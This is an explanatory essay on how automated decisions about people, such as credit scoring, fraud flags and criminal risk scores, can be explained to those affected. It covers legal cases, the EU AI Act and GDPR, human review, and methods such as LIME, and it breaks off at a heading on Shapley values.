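# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect

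## Automated decisions about people and the need for a standard of explanation

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans. Landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers and police also use them, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) by the digital rights group EFF. The affected person is the person the decision is about, and the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the result.

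*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) uses a narrower definition, taken from European data protection law, that counts only decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. The wider definition also includes decisions that a clerk signs but that a number on the clerk's screen has almost entirely determined, which are common enough to be worth including. At European Central Bank (ECB) workshops in 2025, 13 banks reported that people still make most credit decisions, with support from AI, and that small retail loans are the exception. But the banks meant different things by a "human in the loop". The ECB noted in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) that in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

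Far more financial firms are using or testing AI to model credit risk than are letting it make the decisions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk. EconoTimes, in *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*, reports a mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives by the research firm FT Longitude. In that survey, 10% said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank, and 76% expected it to within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the 76% forecast more cautiously than the 10% figure.

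When an automated decision is a refusal, the affected person often receives an explanation, and in some places has a legal right to one. It may be a single sentence, a list of factors or a page of technical description. There is still no settled standard for when such an account counts as an explanation of the decision.

### From the record to the letter

Consider a lender with a very simple system. For each applicant it computes

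S = income in thousands of euros − 10 × number of missed payments

and it approves the loan if S is 20 or more. One applicant earns 30,000 euros a year and has missed two payments. Her S is 30 − 20 = 10, and the lender refuses her.

This small example has all the stages of a real lending decision. It starts with records, such as payslips, bank statements and a credit bureau file. From these the lender selects the input features, which are the facts the system will use. This example has two. The lender leaves out anything else the records may contain, such as the illness during which the applicant missed her payments. The model is the procedure that turns the features into a score, in this case by a multiplication and a subtraction. The score is the number or category attached to a person before anyone acts on it. The lender compares the score with a threshold, the cut-off that turns it into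 a yes or a no. The next stage is the action, which is a refusal here but could be a higher interest rate or a referral to a member of staff. The last stage is the notice, the letter or screen message from which the applicant learns the outcome and perhaps a reason.

Things can go wrong well before the notice. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the general form of such a decision for a lender that uses machine learning: approve if

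p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the applicant's features, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability that a person with those features will repay, and τ (tau) for the threshold. The two small marks matter. The tilde over the x is there because the lender works with the values it has on file, which can differ from the true ones: applicants misreport things, and lenders store wrong data. The hat over the p is there because nobody knows the true probability, only what a model has estimated from past cases. As for τ, no data can fix it. Some people who would have repaid will fall below any cut-off and some who will default will clear it, and the lender has to choose how much of that risk to accept.

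The simple lender can calculate a score correctly and still make the wrong decision if a value on file is wrong. If one of the applicant's two missed payments is a clerical error, her score should have been 20, and the lender should have approved the loan.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The formula doesn't show where the 10 came from. If a credit officer chose it, the formula is a hand-written rule, meaning that a person set every condition and can be asked why. If a program instead tried many values and kept 10 because it best separated past borrowers who repaid from those who did not, the same formula is a statistical model. The reason for the 10 is then a fact about old loans, and nobody at the lender may ever have had an opinion on how much a missed payment should count.

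Most statistical models in use are much larger. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same workshops with 13 banks that credit scoring models are usually built from decision trees. A single decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the income above 25,000 euros? has the applicant missed more than one payment?) that ends in a score. Modellers often add up the results of hundreds of trees, so no single chain of questions accounts for the final score.

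A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from very large bodies of text to produce text of its own. Staff can use one to summarise the records, suggest a rating or draft the letter. In mid-2025, none of the 13 banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for credit scoring. They told the ECB that development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness held them back. Lending practice has been changing since then. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Language models pose a particular problem for explanation because they can produce a fluent reason for a decision whether or not that reason had any part in it.

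### The system and the single decision

A person who asks for an explanation may want to know about the whole system or about one decision. An explanation of the system covers its purpose, the data it uses, how it weighs them and how often it makes mistakes. If an application was refused, an explanation of that decision covers what in the applicant's case led to the refusal.

For the simple lender, describing the system is nearly the same as explaining a decision, since anyone who has the formula and the applicant's two figures can work out the result. But the two can still differ. A second applicant earns 15,000 euros and has never missed a payment. Her score is 15, and the lender refuses her too. "Our system puts heavy weight on missed payments" is a true description of the system, but it does not explain her refusal. With hundreds of trees, the difference is greater, because a feature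 that matters a great deal on average may matter little for a given person, or push the score the other way.

An explanation of a single decision leaves out things that people want to know. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little technical background about one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts a job seeker's chances of employment, or a health wristband for the care of old people. Participants had to decide whether the system should be adopted, and could first ask whatever they liked. They asked about the data, the technical specifications, how people would use the system and the setting for its use. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions of the people deploying it, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Participants were judging a proposal rather than a decision about themselves,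 so someone who has just been refused a loan might start with different questions. Still, a breakdown of a single score would have left many of the participants' questions unanswered.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

Opacity is the state in which those concerned cannot tell how a system produced an output. It has at least three sources.

The first is secrecy. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the applicant cannot find out that a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, even though the sum is easy to follow. A lender may want to stop competitors from copying its model or applicants from gaming it. A less respectable motive is that decision-makers often have little incentive to give people evidence for challenging a decision, as Freiesleben and colleagues observe. Even the system's existence can be kept secret. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human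 Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. The uses it heard about included profiling prisoners and flagging workers for disciplinary action.

Publishing a model removes secrecy, but it helps only people who can understand what the organisation publishes. If the lender puts its model online as a page of program code, most applicants will be unable to follow it, even though a programmer could do so in a minute. This is opacity through lack of expertise, and it can affect the decision-maker too. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 100 firms, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that the firms considered most important. Only 24% of the firms said they knew these third-party systems in depth,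 and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. Staff who do not know how a system works cannot explain it to customers, whether they lack expertise or the supplier keeps its methods secret, as may be the case for some of these firms. The survey covers AI of every kind, not only systems that make decisions about customers.

A complex model can be hard to understand even when its code is open and the reader is an expert. Each step in a model of several hundred decision trees is simple enough to check by hand, but there are too many steps to hold in mind, and the individual steps do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Most of the 13 banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, especially the systems they had built themselves. Some said they could name the risk factors behind an output but could not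 set out the detailed process. The ECB did not test these claims.

The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. Disclosure ends secrecy, and plain language or an adviser who can read code makes up for missing expertise. If the problem is complexity, a decision-maker can switch to a simpler model or add a separate method that approximates what the complex one does, for example by estimating how much each input contributed to the score. Many banks would rather not simplify. In the survey reported by EconoTimes, 63% of the executives would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance.

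### Four true answers and four tests

Return to the applicant with a score of 10. She asks why the lender refused her. Suppose that the lender settled on its formula and threshold after finding that past borrowers with scores below 20 had often defaulted, that is, failed to repay. It can then truthfully give her any of these answers:

- Your score was too low.
- You missed payments.
- Others like you defaulted.
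- Your score is your income in thousands minus 10 for each missed payment, which makes 10, and we require 20.

The first answer would be true of everyone the lender has refused, and she learns from it only that there is a threshold and that she fell short. The second gives her something in her own file to check, but it is incomplete, since a person with the same two missed payments and an income of 40,000 euros would score 20 and get the loan. With the third, the lender begins to defend its rule, and she may reply that she is not those other people. The fourth is the whole calculation. She can verify the arithmetic, spot a wrong entry and see that one missed payment fewer would have been enough, but the calculation doesn't explain why a missed payment should weigh as much as 10,000 euros of yearly income.

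The same is true outside computing. Schmude and colleagues borrow an example from cognitive science, which asks why an alarm clock buzzes. One could answer that a circuit closed, that the clock is designed to wake its owner at the set time, or that its owner wants enough time before leaving for work. All three answers can be true at once, but a person who wants one of them will find the others irrelevant.

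So truth alone is too weak a requirement. What is missing is a criterion of explanation: the standard that an account of an output must meet to count as an explanation of the decision. The industry has no agreed one. The ECB found no common understanding among the 13 banks of what explainability means in practice, so two banks may both call a model explainable and be promising their customers different things. Four tests cover most of what people have in mind:

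- An account is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the output.
- It is understandable if the affected person can draw correct conclusions from it.
- It is justifying if it gives reasons showing that the decision was permissible or right under the rules that govern it.
- It is usable if it helps the affected person to get a better decision next time (recourse) or to demand that someone review or revoke this one (contestation).

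An explanation can pass one test and fail another. The lender's formula, given as program code, is faithful, but most applicants could not understand it. "We do not lend to the self-employed" is easy to understand but false for this lender, because employment status is not among the formula's inputs. Suppose the lender also took 10 points off everyone in a certain postcode and said so plainly. That explanation would be faithful and understandable, but the lender would still have to justify the deduction. "Apply again when you earn 45,000 euros" would work, since the applicant would then score 25, but it misstates her threshold, which is 40,000 euros. A lender with a good justification may still have no recourse to offer her if that justification rests on how earlier borrowers behaved, which she can hardly change.

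The fourth test covers both recourse and contestation, which start from opposite assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a person who seeks recourse, who accepts the decision as correct and wants to change her situation, from a person who contests the decision because she believes it was wrong about her from the start. Advice on how to raise her income is useful to someone seeking recourse but almost insulting to someone contesting the decision.

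Asking affected people whether an explanation helped may not be a reliable way to judge it. In interviews by Schmude and colleagues, participants became more confident in their decisions after hearing the explanations, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and telling how much they had understood.

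## What a score says about one person, and how officials act on it

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a statistical model, and the model gives the refused applicant a 30% chance of default. The lender knows that about 30 in 100 past borrowers with records like hers defaulted, but the 30% is not a measurement of her in the way a blood pressure reading is.

"Like hers" means similar in the features the lender chose to use. If the lender had also recorded why people missed payments, it could have compared her with borrowers who fell behind during an illness, of whom perhaps only 12 in 100 defaulted. Both figures can be correct because they are frequencies in two different groups, and she belongs to both.

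Whether she repays or defaults cannot prove the 30% wrong either, because a 30% chance of default allows for both. Statisticians instead check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people it scores at 30% go on to default. But a model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated without helping the lender identify the better risks.

### What a fraud flag means

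Consider a benefits agency that pays 100,000 people, 1% of whom are committing fraud. It buys a model that flags 90% of the fraudulent recipients and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people with a flag, 900 are committing fraud, which is about 15%. The same calculation in the notation of probability is

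P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

where the vertical bar means "given". A caseworker who hears that the model "catches 90% of fraud" may conclude that a flagged person is 90% likely to have cheated. But the 90% is the share of cheats who get a flag, and the caseworker needs the share of flagged people who are cheats. The two differ so much because honest recipients outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces far more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. Anyone who reads "flagged" as "found to have cheated" will be wrong about 85% of the time.

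The model's overall accuracy does not show this. The model classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but an agency that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of them.

The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common fraud is in the population. If 10% of recipients were committing fraud, the same model would flag 9,000 fraudulent people and 4,500 honest ones, so two flags in three would be right. Test results from another country or benefit may therefore be a poor guide to how often flags are right here.

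The flag is still useful. The chance of fraud is 15% for people with a flag, compared with 1% for all recipients and about 0.1% for people without one, so an agency with few inspectors would do well to send them to the flagged cases first. The harm to honest people depends on what the agency does next. Answering a letter that asks for a payslip takes a recipient about an hour, but stopping her payments may leave her unable to pay the rent. If the agency stopped payments to everyone with a flag, it would cut off five or six honest people for each fraudulent one. Something similar happened on a large scale in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

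The agency could raise the threshold. Suppose the model then catches 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 0.5% of honest recipients. It would flag 600 fraudulent recipients and 495 honest ones, so 55% of flags would be correct, but it would miss 400 fraudulent recipients instead of 100. As with the lender's cut-off, the agency has to choose which errors to accept.

All this limits what an explanation of a flag can do. "The model flagged you because you changed address twice and your income varied" may be faithful, but it could be just as faithful for an honest seasonal worker who moved house twice. It explains why the model produced the flag but does not change the 15%, because the model has already taken the address changes and the income into account.

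### Predicting one thing in place of another

In practice, a model learns from the cases that inspectors opened and confirmed, whereas the example assumed that somebody knows which recipients are fraudulent. If inspectors visited one neighbourhood more than others, they will have confirmed more fraud there. The outcome a model learns to predict is called its target. When the records lack the outcome the decision-maker cares about, developers use a recorded outcome instead, called a proxy target.

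In the best-known case, from American health care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*). The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and sick people generally cost more.

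However, patients also cost less when they get less care. The researchers found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to treatment. So at any score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the threshold above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients in the programme with sicker Black patients, the Black share of those above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

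The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would have revealed little wrong. The hospital could have truthfully told a patient with a low score, "We expect your care to cost little next year, mainly because it cost little last year." If it had written "You have low health needs", it would have told some very sick people something false. An explanation has to name what the algorithm actually predicts, or patients cannot see that the hospital has estimated their costs rather than their health needs.

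### How a court told judges to read a risk score

Criminal courts face the same problem with tools that predict reoffending. Developers usually train these tools on records of new arrests or charges, because nobody has a record of the crimes that police never detect. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may consider such a score at sentencing.

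Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview. It rates three kinds of risk from one to ten, and Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement.

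Loomis argued that this violated the right to due process, that is, to fair legal procedure. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check whether the score was accurate, and the score was about a group rather than about Loomis. The court agreed with part of this. It accepted that COMPAS does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual will reoffend, and that it compares information about the person with data on a similar group. But it upheld the sentence, and it set limits for later cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the community can safely supervise an offender. Any sentencing report that contains the scores must also warn the judge that:

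- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk;
- users must keep monitoring such tools and updating their comparison figures, because populations change.

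These warnings are reasonable, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them. None of them includes the figure the judge most needs: what share of people with this score went on to reoffend, and over what period. A COMPAS score is a rank, so a ten puts the defendant in the riskiest tenth of a comparison group. It does not mean the defendant will almost certainly reoffend, and a judge looking at a tall bar on a chart cannot tell whether it represents a 40% or an 80% chance.

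The warnings are also the same for every defendant. A judge who reads that the scores may overstate the risk of minority offenders does not learn how much to discount a particular defendant's score. Most judges would probably become a little more sceptical of all the scores, including the accurate ones.

The court's answer on secrecy is even weaker. The justices pointed out that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of earlier arrests (12). But he could dispute that number without learning how much it affected his score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

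A rule that a score must not be determinative is also difficult to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but nobody can check it, and people do not always know what swayed them.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The European Union has put much of the duty to make scores readable on the companies that build the systems. Its AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can keep people from getting a loan as examples.

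Article 13 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make the system transparent enough for a decision-maker to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups and help the decision-maker interpret the output.

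For the fraud model, good instructions would give the 90% and the 5%. They might still leave out the 15%, because it also depends on how common fraud is among the agency's recipients, which the supplier may not know. A supplier could comply with Article 13 and the agency could still misread every flag unless someone there calculated the 15%.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little scrutiny. Article 26 requires the decision-maker to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

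These provisions demand more than the Wisconsin warnings, since they cover the design of the system and the choice of staff as well as a paragraph in a report. But they are meant to help the decision-maker, who can be fully aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. Explanations for the affected person are covered separately, in Article 86 of the Act.

### Meaningful human review

Organisations often answer complaints about automated decisions by saying that a human checks the decisions. This is reassuring only if the human review is meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority, competence, time and information to reach a different result.

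A caseworker at the benefits agency might lack any of these. If clearing a flag takes a manager's signature and confirming it takes one click, the caseworker has the authority to clear it but a strong reason not to. A caseworker who wrongly thinks a flag means a 90% chance of fraud is not competent to review it. One who sees only the flag, without the payslips and tenancy records behind it, can do little except agree.

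One person could review the 5,850 flags in about 490 hours at five minutes each, roughly a third of a working year. If properly checking the file and making a telephone call takes two hours per flag, the agency needs 11,700 hours, or about seven full-time staff, and it may not want to hire them if it bought the model to save money.

European guidance from 2017 required that human involvement be "not a token review", as Rijo notes. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch data protection authority has since also held that a rubber stamp is not enough. To detect rubber-stamping, an inspector has to look at what reviewers do. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (December 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software, suggests checking how often reviewers depart from the recommendation, whether they can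 see the underlying data, and whether overruling the tool causes them trouble. It also points out that software can determine the outcome for low-ranked candidates without rejecting them, by hiding them from the recruiter's default view.

The rate at which reviewers disagree with a system is worth measuring if the inspector has some idea of what it should be. At the benefits agency, reviewers who got every case right would overturn about 85% of the flags, so if they upheld 95%, something would be badly wrong. With a system whose recommendations are nearly always correct, careful reviewers could also uphold 95%.

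### Ignoring the advice and following it too closely

Reviewers with good working conditions can still review badly. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, a philosophical paper on why AI systems should be explainable, Buijsman (2026) collects experiments in which people did badly even with help from an accurate system.

People sometimes ignore an AI system's advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the answer from an AI system that was 86% accurate and let them reconsider. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

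Professional recruiters have made the opposite mistake of relying too much on AI. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 of them evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. As Buijsman recounts, those with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped examining the candidates for themselves. Better models may therefore not make oversight easier, because reviewers have less reason to stay alert when errors are rarer. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in a game about risky financial choices, in which players followed AI advice even when it contradicted the information they had and their own assessment.

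Another of these experiments is relevant to the *Loomis* warnings. Yin and colleagues (2019) told participants how accurate a model was before they used it. People who were told 95% agreed with the model 81% of the time, and people who were told 60% still agreed with it 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had more effect. Agreement settled at about 75% among people who saw it get 55% of cases right, and at 85% to 90% among those who saw it get every case right. The participants were lay people doing small online tasks, and a judge with a defendant in the room may take more care. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a standard paragraph about a tool's limitations to have much effect.

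Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of a pretrial risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions on cash bail detectably more accurate. The tool was a simple points system with a published formula, so secrecy cannot have been the problem.

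Showing reviewers an explanation alongside a model's output can make them worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's complete formula, which explained its predictions exactly, and others saw only its prediction. A short formula helped people work out what the model would predict. But participants who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them.

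Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. When checking took as much effort as solving the maze, people tended not to check. Larger rewards for correct answers also made people check more.

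An explanation may help a reviewer when it makes the score easier to check. "The model relied on a second address from March" gives a caseworker something to look up in the tenancy record. A chart of how 40 features pushed the score up or down gives her more to read but nothing specific to verify. This is an inference from studies of mazes and apartments, and it may not carry over to benefit files. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that adding explanations made no significant difference.

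Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid leaving people merely to check AI outputs, and should use AI so that a person can reach and explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. For instance, a recruiter might read the applications first, then use the software to look for candidates she had missed. Employers would then lose much of the labour saving they buy such software for.

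### When the score is already the decision

How much the human contributes also matters legally in Europe. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

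One way around the rule is to have one organisation calculate the score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells banks estimates of how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank made the decision.

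The Court disagreed. Producing the score is itself an automated decision, it held, if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. (What such an explanation must contain was the subject of a later judgment, on the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet.)

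This is a better test than the one in *Loomis* because it concerns what happens across many cases. No one can verify a judge's statement that a score made no difference, but anyone with access to a bank's records can count how often it lends to people with poor scores. The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. If officials follow a score in 80% of cases, they may be deferring to it, or they may have looked carefully and agreed. It is impossible to tell which from a count without some evidence of how they worked.

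On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about its drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) summarises the authority's findings. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through the app while their accounts were deactivated. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. France's data protection authority, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these counted as automated decisions because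 no human took part in them.

The suspicion of fraud was the same kind of inference that the benefits agency makes. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, August 2026) that the systems suspended drivers flagged as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. A driver avoiding a closed road could presumably look much the same in the data. The Dutch authority objected that computers alone had cut off people's income, so it did not need to show that the suspicions were wrong.

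Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Sterling that its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. A court can presumably determine from Uber's records whether permanent deactivations were automated. Even if the authority wins, the case will not settle how much a human must do, because the authority says no human was involved at all.

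Recruitment is likely to raise that harder question. The European Data Protection Board announced in *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* (November 2026) that its 2027 coordinated enforcement action will focus on automated decision-making in recruitment. National authorities that choose to join will examine candidate-screening tools and enforce two related rights: the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the right of access, which lets people ask what an organisation holds on them and how it uses it. Many employers will reply that a recruiter makes the final choice, and the authorities will have to find out whether that recruiter behaves like the ones in Dell'Acqua's experiment who had the better system.

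Relying on candidates to complain may not work. In a survey the Dutch authority published in spring 2026, nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them, PPC Land reports. The rule may also change. Article 22 now gives individuals a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a set of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions.

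## Whether an explanation reports how the decision was made

Suppose the lender now uses a model made of several hundred decision trees. Nobody can tell why an applicant scored 10 by reading such a model, but the lender still has to send her a letter explaining the refusal. It could use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. The letter might then give missed payments as the main reason and income as the second.

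The applicant will read this explanation as a report of how the system reached its decision. It is one only if it passes the first of the four tests, faithfulness. Reviewers need faithful explanations too, because an unfaithful one will lead them to check the wrong thing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing how the decision was made. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness. One of its examples is a program that learns from human explanations and then supplies reasons for a model's decisions. These reasons will read well because the program has learned what good reasons sound like, but nothing ensures that they match the model's calculation. Language models that draft refusal letters raise the same problem. A judge who mistakes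 such a reason for the real basis of a risk score may be worse off than one who gets no reason.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it sounds sensible. "You applied on a Tuesday" would be an absurd reason to refuse a loan, but a badly built model might have used it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation rather than a property of the explanation. That fits the lender, which would like its letter to convince the applicant whether or not the letter is accurate.

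Explanations that help people make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

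An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a simple stand-in model that used race could match many of the original's predictions. The explanation "The model predicts your arrest because you are black" would then be true only of the stand-in. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not use race, and outsiders cannot easily find out because its method is secret.

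A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, then do the same with the inputs it ranks lowest. The result is usually a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking whether it is faithful enough for a particular task or group of cases. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides faithfulness into naming only inputs that had an influence, naming all of those inputs, and covering the model's whole rationale. For the simple lender, "You missed payments" names a real influence but leaves out income.

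### LIME: a simple model near one case

A curve that bends a great deal can look almost straight close up. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on this. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs each one through the model and notes the score. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant. The numbers in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

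ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the applicant's record, f is the lender's model, and G is the set of simple models that may serve as explanations, such as weighted sums of a few inputs. The symbol g stands for one of those simple models, and "argmin" means the g that makes the bracket smallest. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which might rise with the number of inputs in g. L measures how badly g imitates f near the applicant:

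L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered records. For each one, z is the record as the model receives it, and z′ is a simplified version used in the explanation, such as a list of the words a text contains. D(x, z) is the distance between the real record x and the altered record z. The weight π_x(z) shrinks as that distance grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks, and therefore how large an area counts as "near".

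For the simple lender's formula, with no complexity penalty, LIME would recover the true weights: 1 point for each thousand euros of income and −10 for each missed payment. Now suppose the lender stops giving credit for income above 40,000 euros, and the applicant earns 30,000. If the analyst fits LIME only to incomes between 20,000 and 40,000 euros, the result is 1 point per extra thousand. If the analyst gives equal weight to all incomes from zero to 60,000, the best-fitting straight line rises by only about 0.7 points per thousand, because income above 40,000 adds nothing to the score. Both figures are correctly calculated, and they differ only because of the analyst's choice of neighbourhood, which the applicant will probably never hear about.

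LIME can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier sorted 94% of the posts held back for testing correctly. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject, so it might not do as well on other posts. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

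An explanation of how the model treats cases similar to the applicant's is less useful to her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if LIME shows that the model rewards something it should penalise, she has evidence of an error somewhere among those cases, but it may not be an error in her own.

### Shapley values: dividing up the score

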